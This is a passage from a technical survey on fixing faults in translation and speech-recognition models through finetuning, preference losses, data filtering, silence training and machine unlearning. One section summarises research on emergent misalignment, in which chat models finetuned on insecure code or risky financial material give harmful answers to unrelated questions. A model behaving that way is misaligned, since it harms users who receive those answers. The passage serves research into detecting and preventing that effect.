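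The experiment doesn't fully establish that vocabulary is the cause. In most domains the random addition was many times larger, so we can't tell what a small random addition would have done. For the Koran and business dialogue, the two additions were similar in size and worked about equally well. Part of the benefit may come from adding old data, whatever its vocabulary.

### What each remedy needs

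The choice of remedy depends heavily on whether the developer has the original training data.

| Remedy | Original data needed | Other requirements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in old examples | Throughout training | Somewhat longer training | Protects mainly what the examples cover |
| Elastic weight consolidation | A sample, once | The old weights and an importance value for each | Fails when the new task has to change the protected weights |
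| Distillation | None | Running the old model during training | Also preserves the old model's faults |
| Adapters and LoRA | None, but mixing it in can greatly reduce damage | Storage for each fix | Can forget as much as full finetuning |
| Training fewer weights | None | A rule for choosing the weights | Reduces side effects without removing them |

A developer who lacks the data can often use similar public text instead. This is harder for abilities nobody thinks to include, such as the languages that the Malay version of Whisper lost.

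Distillation during finetuning, much as in retraining, uses the old model's output probabilities as an additional target. Cao and colleagues adapted it to a series of updates by giving the old model more weight each time, from about half of the target at the second stage to about four-fifths at the fifth, so that every stage's data has roughly equal influence. They tested this by training a German–English model on five equal parts of a small dataset in turn. It reached a BLEU score of 35.2, compared with 34.5 for ordinary finetuning and 37.7 for training on all the data together. Unlike the parliamentary model, theirs started from only about 41,000 sentence pairs, and finetuning is a weaker substitute for retraining when the original model still has most of the task to learn.

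In *Neural Network Surgery*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) reduced side effects by changing fewer weights. Their method starts by training all the weights and regularly restores the original values of those that have changed least. They applied it to two dialogue models with 22 million weights each, using a much smaller substitute for the original training data. Changing 5 million weights worked as well as changing all 22 million. To measure side effects, they correlated each reply's BLEU score before the update with its score afterwards, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Changing fewer weights raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.33 on one dataset and from 0.31 to 0.39 on the other. These correlations are still low, so many replies changed in unintended ways.

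### Losing languages

Multilingual translation models can lose languages that are missing from the finetuning data. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, compared M2M-124, an encoder-decoder for translation, with chat models from the Qwen and Llama families. Finetuning on 117,000 sentence pairs caused little forgetting in most of the models. After finetuning on 54 million pairs, M2M-124 could hardly translate into a language missing from the new data, with BLEU close to zero. Larger models forgot less. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, LoRA caused about as much forgetting as full finetuning.

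The chat models forgot less, apparently because users choose the output language with a written instruction. M2M-124 instead uses a special token for each language, and it stops responding properly to tokens that are absent from finetuning. When Liu and Niehues finetuned a small Qwen model with language tokens, its average COMET score on languages missing from the new data fell from 64.0 to 60.9, whereas finetuning with written instructions raised it to 65.3. This suggests that the method of selecting a language matters more than whether the model has a separate encoder.

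A chat model can still forget combinations of languages it knows. In one experiment, Llama 3 was trained on German and Czech only in pairs with English. For combinations missing from the training data, such as German to Czech, the share of outputs in the right language fell from 85% to 22%. The model had learned to answer German with English. Writing the training instructions in the target language brought the share back to 82%.

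### Losing control over the translation

A translator built on a chat model can also lose the ability to follow style instructions. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on a million Spanish–English examples and compared remedies. They tested the model's general abilities, such as mathematics and coding, and whether it still followed requests for formal language, a particular grammatical gender, or a longer or shorter translation.

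| Method | General abilities | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Freezing the bottom four layers | 54.3 | 32.5 |
| Penalty for departing from the old model's outputs | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| LoRA | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Selective pull towards the old weights | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| Mixing in general and instruction examples | 60.6 | 67.0 |
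| The same mix, with differently worded instructions | 60.9 | 33.7 |

Every finetuned model in the table reached a COMET score of 86.8 to 87.0, up from 86.0. Elastic weight consolidation almost fully preserved the general abilities, even though the researchers estimated the importance of each weight from 10,000 public examples rather than Llama's training data. But it did almost nothing to preserve the model's ability to follow translation instructions. Scholz and colleagues suspect that this ability depends on weights that translation training keeps changing, while mathematics depends more on weights that it hardly affects, but they did not measure how far individual weights moved.

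Mixing 2,400 examples into a million preserved most of the control. The benefit disappeared when their instructions were worded differently from those in the test, so the model had partly memorised the prompts. Examples of gender control didn't preserve formality control either. A developer who wants to keep such a control has to train on it, probably with varied wording, and test it with wording the model hasn't seen.

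For Spanish, a gain of one COMET point was too small to justify the loss of control. Finetuning is much easier to justify when the original model translates badly. On Amharic to English, the same researchers raised a smaller Llama model's score from 45.6 to 71.5, while its general abilities fell by 6.3 points.

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) also reports that finetuning language models on sentence pairs alone damages useful translation abilities. It proposes adding text in a single language to the training set, which may help preserve them.

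### Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised finetuning, the method described so far, the model learns to imitate a fixed answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a Qwen chat model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's old abilities. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

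They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's output probabilities on the new task. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the new inputs:

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the old model gives one good translation a probability of 0.5, another good one 0.1 and a bad one 0.4, and the second good translation is the reference. Supervised training might change these probabilities to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Reinforcement learning rewards both good translations, so it might change them to 0.825, 0.165 and 0.01, which keeps the 5:1 ratio between the good translations. Both methods make the bad translation equally rare, but the divergence between the old and new models is 3.2 with supervised training and 1.2 with reinforcement learning.

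This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the old classifier's predictions, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests training a translation model on lightly edited versions of its own output instead of new human translations, though the study didn't test that.

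Other work also attributes the advantage to training on the model's own current outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports severe forgetting when all the training answers came from the model before finetuning, but less when the model being trained generated new answers at the start of each pass. The method that causes less forgetting can take longer. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a Qwen chat model learned science questions more slowly through reinforcement learning.

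There is less evidence for translation. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes an experiment on Tibetan–Chinese translation with a Qwen model. The reward was mainly the similarity in meaning between the model's translation and the reference. The resulting model scored 5.15 points higher on a Chinese reading test than one trained by supervised finetuning. However, the reinforcement stage used a learning rate 40 times lower and one pass over the data instead of three, so gentler training may explain part of the difference.

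Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. Scholz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues that found substantial forgetting when a model learned a series of reasoning tasks with images through reinforcement learning. The method also needs a reliable score for each output, which a developer may not have. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes an alternative called self-distillation finetuning. The model generates its own answers, and a teacher that has been shown a correct example supervises them, so the developer doesn't need a separate scoring program. None of these comparisons used an encoder-decoder translator.

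### Changes far outside the task

Finetuning can also change how a chat model behaves on subjects that have nothing to do with the new examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models finetuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the examples as well as the code itself.

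Later studies found the effect with other data and models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites results showing the effect even when very few weights are trained, using a single LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible rank.

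Researchers disagree about the cause. The persona study proposes that the models already contain internal patterns associated with a harmful character, and that narrow finetuning strengthens them. Blocking those patterns throughout finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been finetuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the problem worse. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied widely between questions, and that a model's internal activations before finetuning could be used to predict which answers would be affected.

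All these experiments used language models, and none trained them to translate. An encoder-decoder that only translates has no general conversational behaviour to corrupt, so the risk mainly concerns translators built on chat models, especially if users can ask them other questions. Estimates of the risk also depend on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which changing the judge or threshold substantially changed the amount of misalignment found in identical outputs, and in which the usual measure could not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

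## Deleting a behaviour by finetuning on corrected outputs

Developers can also remove a fault by finetuning. They collect inputs that trigger it, pair them with correct outputs and train the existing model on those pairs. Raunak and Menezes described retraining as the usual method for deletions, but in two recent studies, one of a translator and one of a speech recogniser, finetuning alone removed much of a fault. Some versions of the training failed badly in both studies, and those failures help to explain what the training has to include.

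### An early comparison on image classifiers

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, compared finetuning on a model's failures with removing the data that caused them. They swapped some labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cat and dog, and trained one image classifier on handwritten digits and another on small photographs. They collected the test images that each model got wrong, used half for the repair and kept the other half to check whether the repair generalised.

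To find the harmful data, they trained a copy of the model on the failures with their correct labels, using elastic weight consolidation to limit other changes. Each training example z then received the score

$$r(z) = \log p(z \mid \theta) - \log p(z \mid \theta_{F})$$

where θ stands for the original weights and θ_F for the weights after training on the failures. If the probability of an example's label drops from 0.9 to 0.3, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. A high score means that the example conflicts with the corrections. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples and continued training the original model on the rest.

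The alternative was to finetune directly on the failures, with a penalty for changing the weights. This fixed more of the held-out failures than removing data did, but it lowered accuracy on images the original model had classified correctly, by 6% for the digits and 21% for the photographs. Combining finetuning with data removal gave the best balance between fixing failures and preserving accuracy.

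Tanno and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, and it tested a classifier, which picks one label rather than writing a sentence as a translation model does. Still, the losses are large enough to explain why a developer in 2022 might have avoided using finetuning to delete a behaviour.

### Correcting a translator's hallucinations

Tang and colleagues tried to remove hallucinations from ALMA-7B-R, a decoder-only translator with 7 billion weights, built on Llama 2. They studied translation from English into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. Depending on the language, between 58% and 86% of the hallucinations were loops. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals made hallucinations more likely in some languages. But a sentence that caused a hallucination in one language rarely did so in another, so it would be hard to write a rule that predicts hallucinations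 from the source.

The researchers instead searched for hallucinations in bulk. They sampled 27 million English news sentences, filtered out the noisy ones and had the model translate the remaining 25.5 million. They used a separate network, BLASER 2.0-QE, to score how close each translation was in meaning to its source, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), and counted any translation that scored 2.5 or less as a hallucination. Native speakers checked a sample of the flagged translations and found severe errors in 97% of those in Chinese and 87% of those in German.

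The same model then generated 40 alternative translations of each flagged sentence by random sampling, and another network picked the one closest in meaning to the source. In a trial on separate sentences, 99.6% of the replacements passed the BLASER test, so the model could nearly always produce an acceptable translation that its normal decoding method had missed. After discarding the few replacements that failed, the researchers had 16,612 pairs of good and bad translations, about one pair for every 1,500 sentences translated. For German, the yield was one pair for every 14,000.

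Fixing these loops didn't require anyone to explain them or write corrections by hand, which weakens the argument that developers can't design a data-based fix for a strange output nobody can explain. However, the replacements are not always good translations. For the fragment "In addition to the No.", the preferred Czech version was "Kromě čísla No.", which repeats "number" but doesn't continue counting.

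The search takes most of the computing time. Judging by the researchers' timings, translating 25.5 million sentences took at least 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia V100 chips, whereas finetuning usually took less than an hour on eight newer chips.

### The preference loss and the likelihood loss

Ordinary finetuning would train the model only on the good translations. Tang and colleagues also used the bad ones, through preference optimisation, a family of methods that train a model to favour one output over another. With y⁺ as the good translation of x and y⁻ as the hallucination, their loss is essentially

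$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^{+} \mid x)}{p(y^{-} \mid x)}\right) - \log p(y^{+} \mid x)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The first term is the preference loss, which falls as the good translation becomes more probable relative to the hallucination. The second is the likelihood loss, the same cross-entropy as in ordinary finetuning. (The researchers also gave slightly more weight to pairs with a larger difference in quality.)

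To see what each term contributes, they trained models with one or both and counted hallucinations in about 473,000 sentences per language.

| Target language | Original model | Preference loss only | Likelihood loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |
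| Average rate | 0.127% | 3.556% | 0.078% | 0.005% |

Training on the good translations alone made hallucinations more frequent in three of the five languages. The lower average hallucination rate comes almost entirely from Chinese. Training on corrected outputs is therefore not enough here, perhaps because making one good translation more probable does little to stop the model from starting a loop elsewhere.

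The preference loss alone worked fairly well in four languages but badly in Russian, where the model hallucinated on nearly 18% of sentences. Tang and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible cause is that the preference loss depends only on the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities, so it can fall while both outputs become less likely. Suppose the good translation starts with a log probability of −20 and the hallucination with −10. The preference loss is 1.31. If training moves them to −50 and −90, the loss drops to 0.02, although the good translation has become about ten trillion times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other outputs, and the preference loss doesn't control which ones.

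*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to outputs that are just as good, but the paper also shows cases where it moves to outputs with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers dropped sharply on test data as well as in training. The likelihood loss prevents this drop because, in the example, the drop would raise the likelihood loss from 20 to 50, far more than it would lower the preference loss.

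The choice of validation data may have made the Russian failure harder to detect. The researchers mostly tuned their settings on small sets of sentences on which the original model had hallucinated. Such a set can show whether the old faults are gone, but not whether there are new ones in sentences the model used to translate well.

### What the translation fix changed

On the final test sentences, training with both terms cut the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005%, a reduction of 96%. General translation got slightly worse, as the average COMET score fell from 81.8 to 80.8. The researchers then mixed in about 21,700 preference pairs that ALMA-7B-R's developers had used to improve its general quality. This raised COMET to 81.6 and left the hallucination rate at 0.005%. BLEU rose from 25.2 for the original model to 27.3 after training on hallucinations alone, and was 26.2 with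 the mixture, so a developer who checked only BLEU would have missed the decline in COMET.

Tang and colleagues used BLASER both to select the training pairs and to count the remaining hallucinations, so the model might have learned only to satisfy BLASER. To check, they used a simple program that flags repeated phrases. The rate it measured fell from 0.81% to 0.06%, which confirms that most of the loops had gone. The improvement was smaller for milder errors. The rate of translations scoring 3 or less fell by 75%, from 1.07% to 0.27%.

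The fix also worked for languages that were not in the hallucination data. In translations into Spanish, French and Italian, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.273% to 0.030%. The model seems to have learned to avoid hallucinations more generally, rather than just memorising 16,612 separate corrections.

Across the five original languages, the final model still hallucinated 120 times in more than two million translations. More than 60% of these hallucinations were negative flips, meaning that the original model had not hallucinated on the same sentence.

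Removing a loop doesn't guarantee a correct translation either. For a headline about drought plans "stepped up due to water demand", the original model kept repeating a German phrase about increased water availability. The finetuned model wrote a complete headline, but it still attributed the plans to rising water availability ("steigender Wasserverfügbarkeit"), which is nearly the opposite of the source.

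A service could instead run the detector on every translation and replace the bad ones. This would have cut the hallucination rate to 0.002%, but it adds delay and computation to every request. The finetuning loss doesn't require a decoder-only model, so the method should also work on encoder-decoders, but the researchers didn't try it on one. Meta's encoder-decoder NLLB-3.3B hallucinated on 1.74% of the same sentences, so it would have supplied training pairs more quickly.

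### Corrections of an older model's mistakes

The bad translations in that study came from the model being corrected, but companies often have only stale corrections, which human editors made to an older system's output. *StalePO* compared several ways of using them. It used about 24,000 corrected English–Hindi translations, and the newer model was GPT-OSS, an open language model with 120 billion weights. It measured the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks.

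Finetuning on the corrections raised this share by only 1.8 percentage points. Direct preference optimisation, a common method similar to the preference loss above, left it practically unchanged (−0.4). The corrections contained useful information, because the researchers had selected them for style and fluency, where the new model was weak. But human editors tend to change as little as possible. In wording, 55% of the corrections were closer to the old system's translation and only 24% to the new model's. A model that imitates the corrections therefore also picks up the old system's phrasing.

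The method that worked makes both the old translation and its correction less probable, and lowers the old translation more. To stop this from damaging the model, it adds a penalty based on y_b, the translation that the new model produced before finetuning:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_b \mid x)}{p_{\text{now}}(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

The penalty is 0.69 if the probability of that translation halves, and zero if it stays the same or rises. Lowering the probability of both outputs without this penalty gained 0.6 points. Adding the penalty raised the gain to 7.4, and also limiting the change at each token raised it to 14.9. As with ALMA-7B-R, lowering the probability of bad outputs helped much more when another term protected good ones.

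The method lowered the share of segments that passed the accuracy check by 5.4 points, or by 3.5 points when professional translators judged a smaller sample. Most of the drop came from short passages left in English. The usual scores were misleading, because BLEU measured against the human corrections rose by 8.4 points with plain finetuning but fell by one point with the method that improved quality most.

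Old corrections are still worth imitating when they are better than the new model's output in every respect. But a complaint about the previous version of a translator is weaker evidence about the current one, so it helps to run the old inputs through the new model first to see which faults remain.

### Filtering out a teacher's mistakes

In speech recognition, developers often train a new model, the student, on transcripts that Whisper produces from unlabelled audio. Whisper sometimes invents sentences when nobody is speaking, so they filter the transcripts first. *Distil-Whisper* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2023) used word error rate to select the best transcripts for its student. The pipeline for Nvidia's Granary dataset removes hallucinations.

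Zolkepli argues that such filters clean the data without correcting the behaviour. If Whisper transcribes a clip of music as "thank you for watching", the filter drops the clip, so the student never learns from the false transcript. But the training data also lacks that clip with a blank transcript, which would have taught the student the right response. If every remaining clip contains speech, no example teaches it to leave the transcript blank when there is none.

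Cutting recordings into spoken segments removes the same evidence. Zolkepli ran Whisper on several audio collections and searched the output for long runs of one repeated token, or words where a voice activity detector (a program that separates speech from other sound) found no speech. The search kept 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which takes its audio from YouTube without cutting it to speech. GigaSpeech also uses YouTube audio, along with podcasts, but its clips follow the speech closely, and the search kept only 0.41% of them.

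The argument is plausible but untested, because Zolkepli didn't measure any student trained on filtered transcripts. Gandhi and colleagues report that their student, which was trained on such transcripts, hallucinated less than Whisper on long recordings. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, but long recordings are mostly speech, and the argument is mainly about audio without speech.

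Filtering did reduce hallucinations in the English–German translators described earlier, probably because the filtered corpus still contained millions of good translations. A speech corpus without silent clips, however, has no examples of the right response to silence.

### Training on silence alone

The obvious way to stop a speech recogniser from inventing text when no one is speaking is to train it on music, noise and silence with blank transcripts. *Less is More* (2024) describes a mild version of this for Canary, Nvidia's speech recogniser. Training for robustness to noise cut the invented text from 95.6 to 70.8 characters a minute on 48 hours of audio that contained no speech apart from some singing.

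The Malay version of Whisper that was also trained on such audio shows a much larger effect. It produced words for 9.3% of 1,168 clips of everyday sounds, compared with 89.9% for Whisper large-v3. As noted earlier, it also recovered fewer spoken phrases (41.1%, against 69.8% for large-v3). The blank transcripts may not account for the whole loss, because the developers started from the smaller large-v3-turbo, which recovers 68.0%, and also trained the model on a lot of Malay speech.

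Blank transcripts can still do this kind of damage, because a model can lower its loss on them without learning to recognise silence. A model that ignored the audio would minimise its loss by giving the blank transcript a probability equal to its share of the training data. If 77% of the examples were blank, the odds in favour of writing nothing would be 0.77/0.23, or more than three to one, for every recording. This resembles the effect of the constant that Borodin and colleagues added to the end token's score, which silenced speech along with noise. A real model uses the audio, but the blank examples still bias it towards writing nothing when the speech is short or unclear.

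### Adding spoken examples of the same phrases

Zolkepli tried to counter this pressure with recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. These phrases recur, so they can be listed. Four public lists provided 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, most of them from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). Zolkepli kept the 3,882 usable phrases that had turned up at least twice, turned them into audio with text-to-speech programs, and discarded clips that Whisper could not transcribe well enough. This left 22,845 clips for training and 6,267 for testing, in 83 languages.

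The experiment finetuned Whisper large-v3 in 33 configurations, most of them using LoRA, that varied the learning rate and which weights were trained. Each configuration ran twice. The first run used 36,183 clips of noise, music, silence, Malay speech and repeated words, 77% of them with blank transcripts. The second added clips of the spoken phrases, which lowered the blank share to 47%. In the second run, the correct transcript was "thank you for watching" when somebody said it and blank when nobody spoke.

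Finetuning without the spoken phrases mostly made the model worse. In the 30 pairs where both versions kept the English word error rate at 4.0% or less, the models trained without these phrases still produced words for 80% to 98% of 4,421 real recordings without speech, compared with 99.9% for the original model. Their recovery of spoken phrases fell from 69.8% to between 54% and 60%.

Adding the phrases made the model invent words on fewer voice-free clips in 31 of the 33 pairs and recover more phrases in 32. The median changes were a drop of 11.8 percentage points in clips with invented words and a rise of 18.6 points in phrases recovered. In all 30 pairs that kept English accuracy, the version with spoken phrases invented words on fewer voice-free clips.

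The table shows three of the pairs, which differ in LoRA rank. In all three, both the attention and feed-forward weights were trained at a learning rate of 0.0005.

| Model | Words over real voice-free audio | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate | Average character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 0.305 |
| Rank 16, without spoken phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 0.537 |
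| Rank 16, with spoken phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 0.385 |
| Rank 64, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 0.680 |
| Rank 64, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 0.398 |
| Rank 128, without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 0.839 |
| Rank 128, with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 0.464 |

Zolkepli picks the rank-64 model with spoken phrases as the best. It cut the share of the 42 empty-room recordings with invented words from 61.9% to 2.4%, or one clip. However, it makes about 17% more errors than large-v3 in English and 30% more on average across 58 languages. It also falls outside the 4.0% limit that Zolkepli describes as the range anybody would ship. Of the models within that limit, the rank-16 model invents words least often. It loses no English accuracy but still invents words on 61.1% of voice-free recordings.

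The rank-64 and rank-128 pairs are also the two exceptions in which adding the spoken phrases made the model less quiet. Without the phrases, these models were quiet partly because they had lost the ability to transcribe. The rank-128 model trained without them recovered fewer than a third of the spoken phrases and made three times as many errors in English. A developer who tested only on silence would have chosen that model. The training loss would have been misleading too, because a blank transcript is easy to predict. Most of the LoRA models trained without spoken phrases reached a lower loss than any trained with them.

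Every finetuned model did worse on average than large-v3 across the 58 languages. The spoken phrases reduced this damage in 31 of 33 pairs but never removed it. The average depends heavily on a few languages that Whisper transcribes very badly, such as Amharic and Khmer, so it is a poor measure of the loss in a typical language. Each run lasted only 1,000 updates, and longer training might reduce or increase the damage.

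Which weights were trained also mattered. With the spoken phrases included, models wrote words for 76% to 91% of the voice-free clips when only the attention weights were trained, and for 24% to 81% when the feed-forward weights were trained too. A small LoRA on both did better than a much larger one on attention alone. But *Calm-Whisper* reports a large reduction in such output from finetuning just three attention heads, so attention weights may be enough if a developer picks the right ones.

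The experiment doesn't show why the spoken phrases help. Adding them also added speech in 83 languages and lowered the share of blank transcripts, and either change could have helped regardless of which phrases were spoken. A fairer test would compare them with 22,845 recordings of other short phrases. The test phrases also came from the same text-to-speech pipeline as the training phrases, so some of the improvement in recovery may come from training on synthetic voices, though that can't explain why the models produced less text on real recordings.

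### Examples of when to give the output

A fault is often an output that is right for some inputs and wrong for others. For example, people do say "thank you for watching", and "Meter" is the right German for "metres". If every training example shows the output as a mistake, the model can fit the data by never producing it. Zolkepli distinguishes suppression, in which the model produces an output less often for all inputs, from discrimination, in which it learns when the output is correct. Each training pair in the translation study contained a bad and a good translation of the same source, so it showed both what to avoid and what to write.

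A list of banned phrases only suppresses the behaviour. When large-v3 produced text for voice-free audio, the text exactly matched a phrase on Zolkepli's list 54% of the time. But about a fifth of the outputs for clips with speech also matched, so deleting those phrases could remove real speech from the transcript. The list is safe to use only after another program has established that nobody is speaking.

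The same reasoning applies to the "yards" error, although neither study tested it. Finetuning only on sentences in which "Meter" is wrong might teach the model to write "Yards" for "metres" as well. A safer training set would pair "ten yards" with "zehn Yards" and "ten metres" with "zehn Meter", and add ordinary sentences without units to limit forgetting. The test set also needs both units, with separate counts for yards translated as metres and metres translated as yards, because an average over both could hide that the model had exchanged one error for the other.

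## Removing the influence of training examples without full retraining

Some people want their data's influence removed from a model even though they have no complaint about its output. A patient may withdraw consent for recordings that a hospital used to finetune a speech recogniser, or a company's licence to use a publisher's books may expire after it has trained a translator on them. Deleting the files doesn't change the model, which may have memorised parts of them. Finetuning on corrected outputs doesn't help either, because there is no wrong output to correct.

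In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) connect data deletion requests with three privacy laws: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act and Canada's PIPEDA. They say the GDPR obliges companies to take "reasonable steps" to erase a person's data on request, and they want to hold machine-learning models to the same standard. Retraining a model without the data would meet these demands, but retraining a large model for every request takes too much compute. Unlearning methods try to reach the same result with less compute.

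### The retrained model as the standard

As before, A is the training procedure and D is the training data. Let D_f be the forget set (the examples to remove) and D_r the retain set (everything else). The standard is A(D_r), a model retrained without the forget set.

Because training is partly random, A(D_r), the model retrained without the removed examples, is different each time. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore count unlearning as exact if it is as likely as retraining to produce any given model. Nobody can check this by inspecting the final weights, since models trained on the same data may have different weights. The procedure itself has to guarantee it by keeping the removed examples out of every step that led to those weights. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard, because it only limits each example's influence.

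Approximate unlearning allows some difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *KGA*, use a definition with a tolerance ε:

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[U \in T]}{\Pr[A(D_r) \in T]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

U is the model that unlearning produces, and T is any set of possible models. Suppose T contains all models that translate "Schwester" as "sister", and retraining produces such a model 20% of the time. With ε = 0.1, unlearning must produce one between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time.

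Most methods for large networks come with no proof of such a bound. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) call them empirical unlearning in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*. Researchers can test these methods against a retrained model if the model is small. For large language models, a retrained model is generally not available, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Researchers then settle for the looser goal of a model that no longer has the forget set memorised and keeps everything else.

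### Sharded retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues achieve exact unlearning by preparing for deletions before the first training run. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model's weights before each one. The deployed system combines the outputs of all the models, for example by majority vote. To delete an example, the developer finds its shard, loads the weights saved before its slice was added, and retrains from there without the example. The other models were not trained on the example, so they don't need to change.

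With 20 shards, one request affects a twentieth of the data, but the advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If K requests fall at random on S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

With 20 shards, 8 requests affect 34% of them, 18 affect 60% and 60 affect 95%. This fits the researchers' finding that sharding saves time only when the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards. Slicing always saves some time but requires storing many copies of the weights. In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

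On harder tasks, accuracy can fall sharply because each model learns from so little data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast as retraining and lowered accuracy by 19 points. Starting each shard's model from a pretrained one reduced the drop to about two points.

Another difficulty is that translation models can't be combined by majority vote, as image classifiers can, because each model may translate the same sentence differently. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes the same problem with database tasks, which required new ways of combining outputs. A translation system could combine the models as an ensemble, but it would then have to run all of them for every sentence.

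SISA also doesn't help a developer whose model already exists. Qiu and colleagues describe variants that freeze a pretrained model and apply SISA only to small added components. These variants make it easier to remove finetuning data, but they can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Approximate methods start from the finished model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set. The developer changes the sign of the usual loss, so that lowering it makes the examples less probable:

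$$L_{\text{GA}} = \sum_{(x,y) \in D_f} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested unlearning on language models with up to 2.7 billion weights. They counted a text as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. This took only a few updates and did little harm to the larger models. But forgetting many texts at once damaged the models substantially, and forgetting them in small groups, one after another, worked better.

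Gradient ascent can do so much harm because its loss has no lower limit. Once the model has stopped producing a text, training can still lower the loss by pushing the text's log probability from −20 to −200 and then to −2,000. All that time, it changes weights that other outputs depend on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model soon writes gibberish. Their alternative resembles the preference losses used to correct a translator's hallucinations, but with only the bad output:

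$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_f} \log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, r and the weight are both 1, so the two methods are identical. With β = 0.1, the weight drops to about 0.1 by the time the text has become ten trillion times less likely. Each example therefore has less effect as the model forgets it.

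Zhang and colleagues tested negative preference optimisation on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to forget 10% of the authors. Negative preference optimisation, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget 50%.

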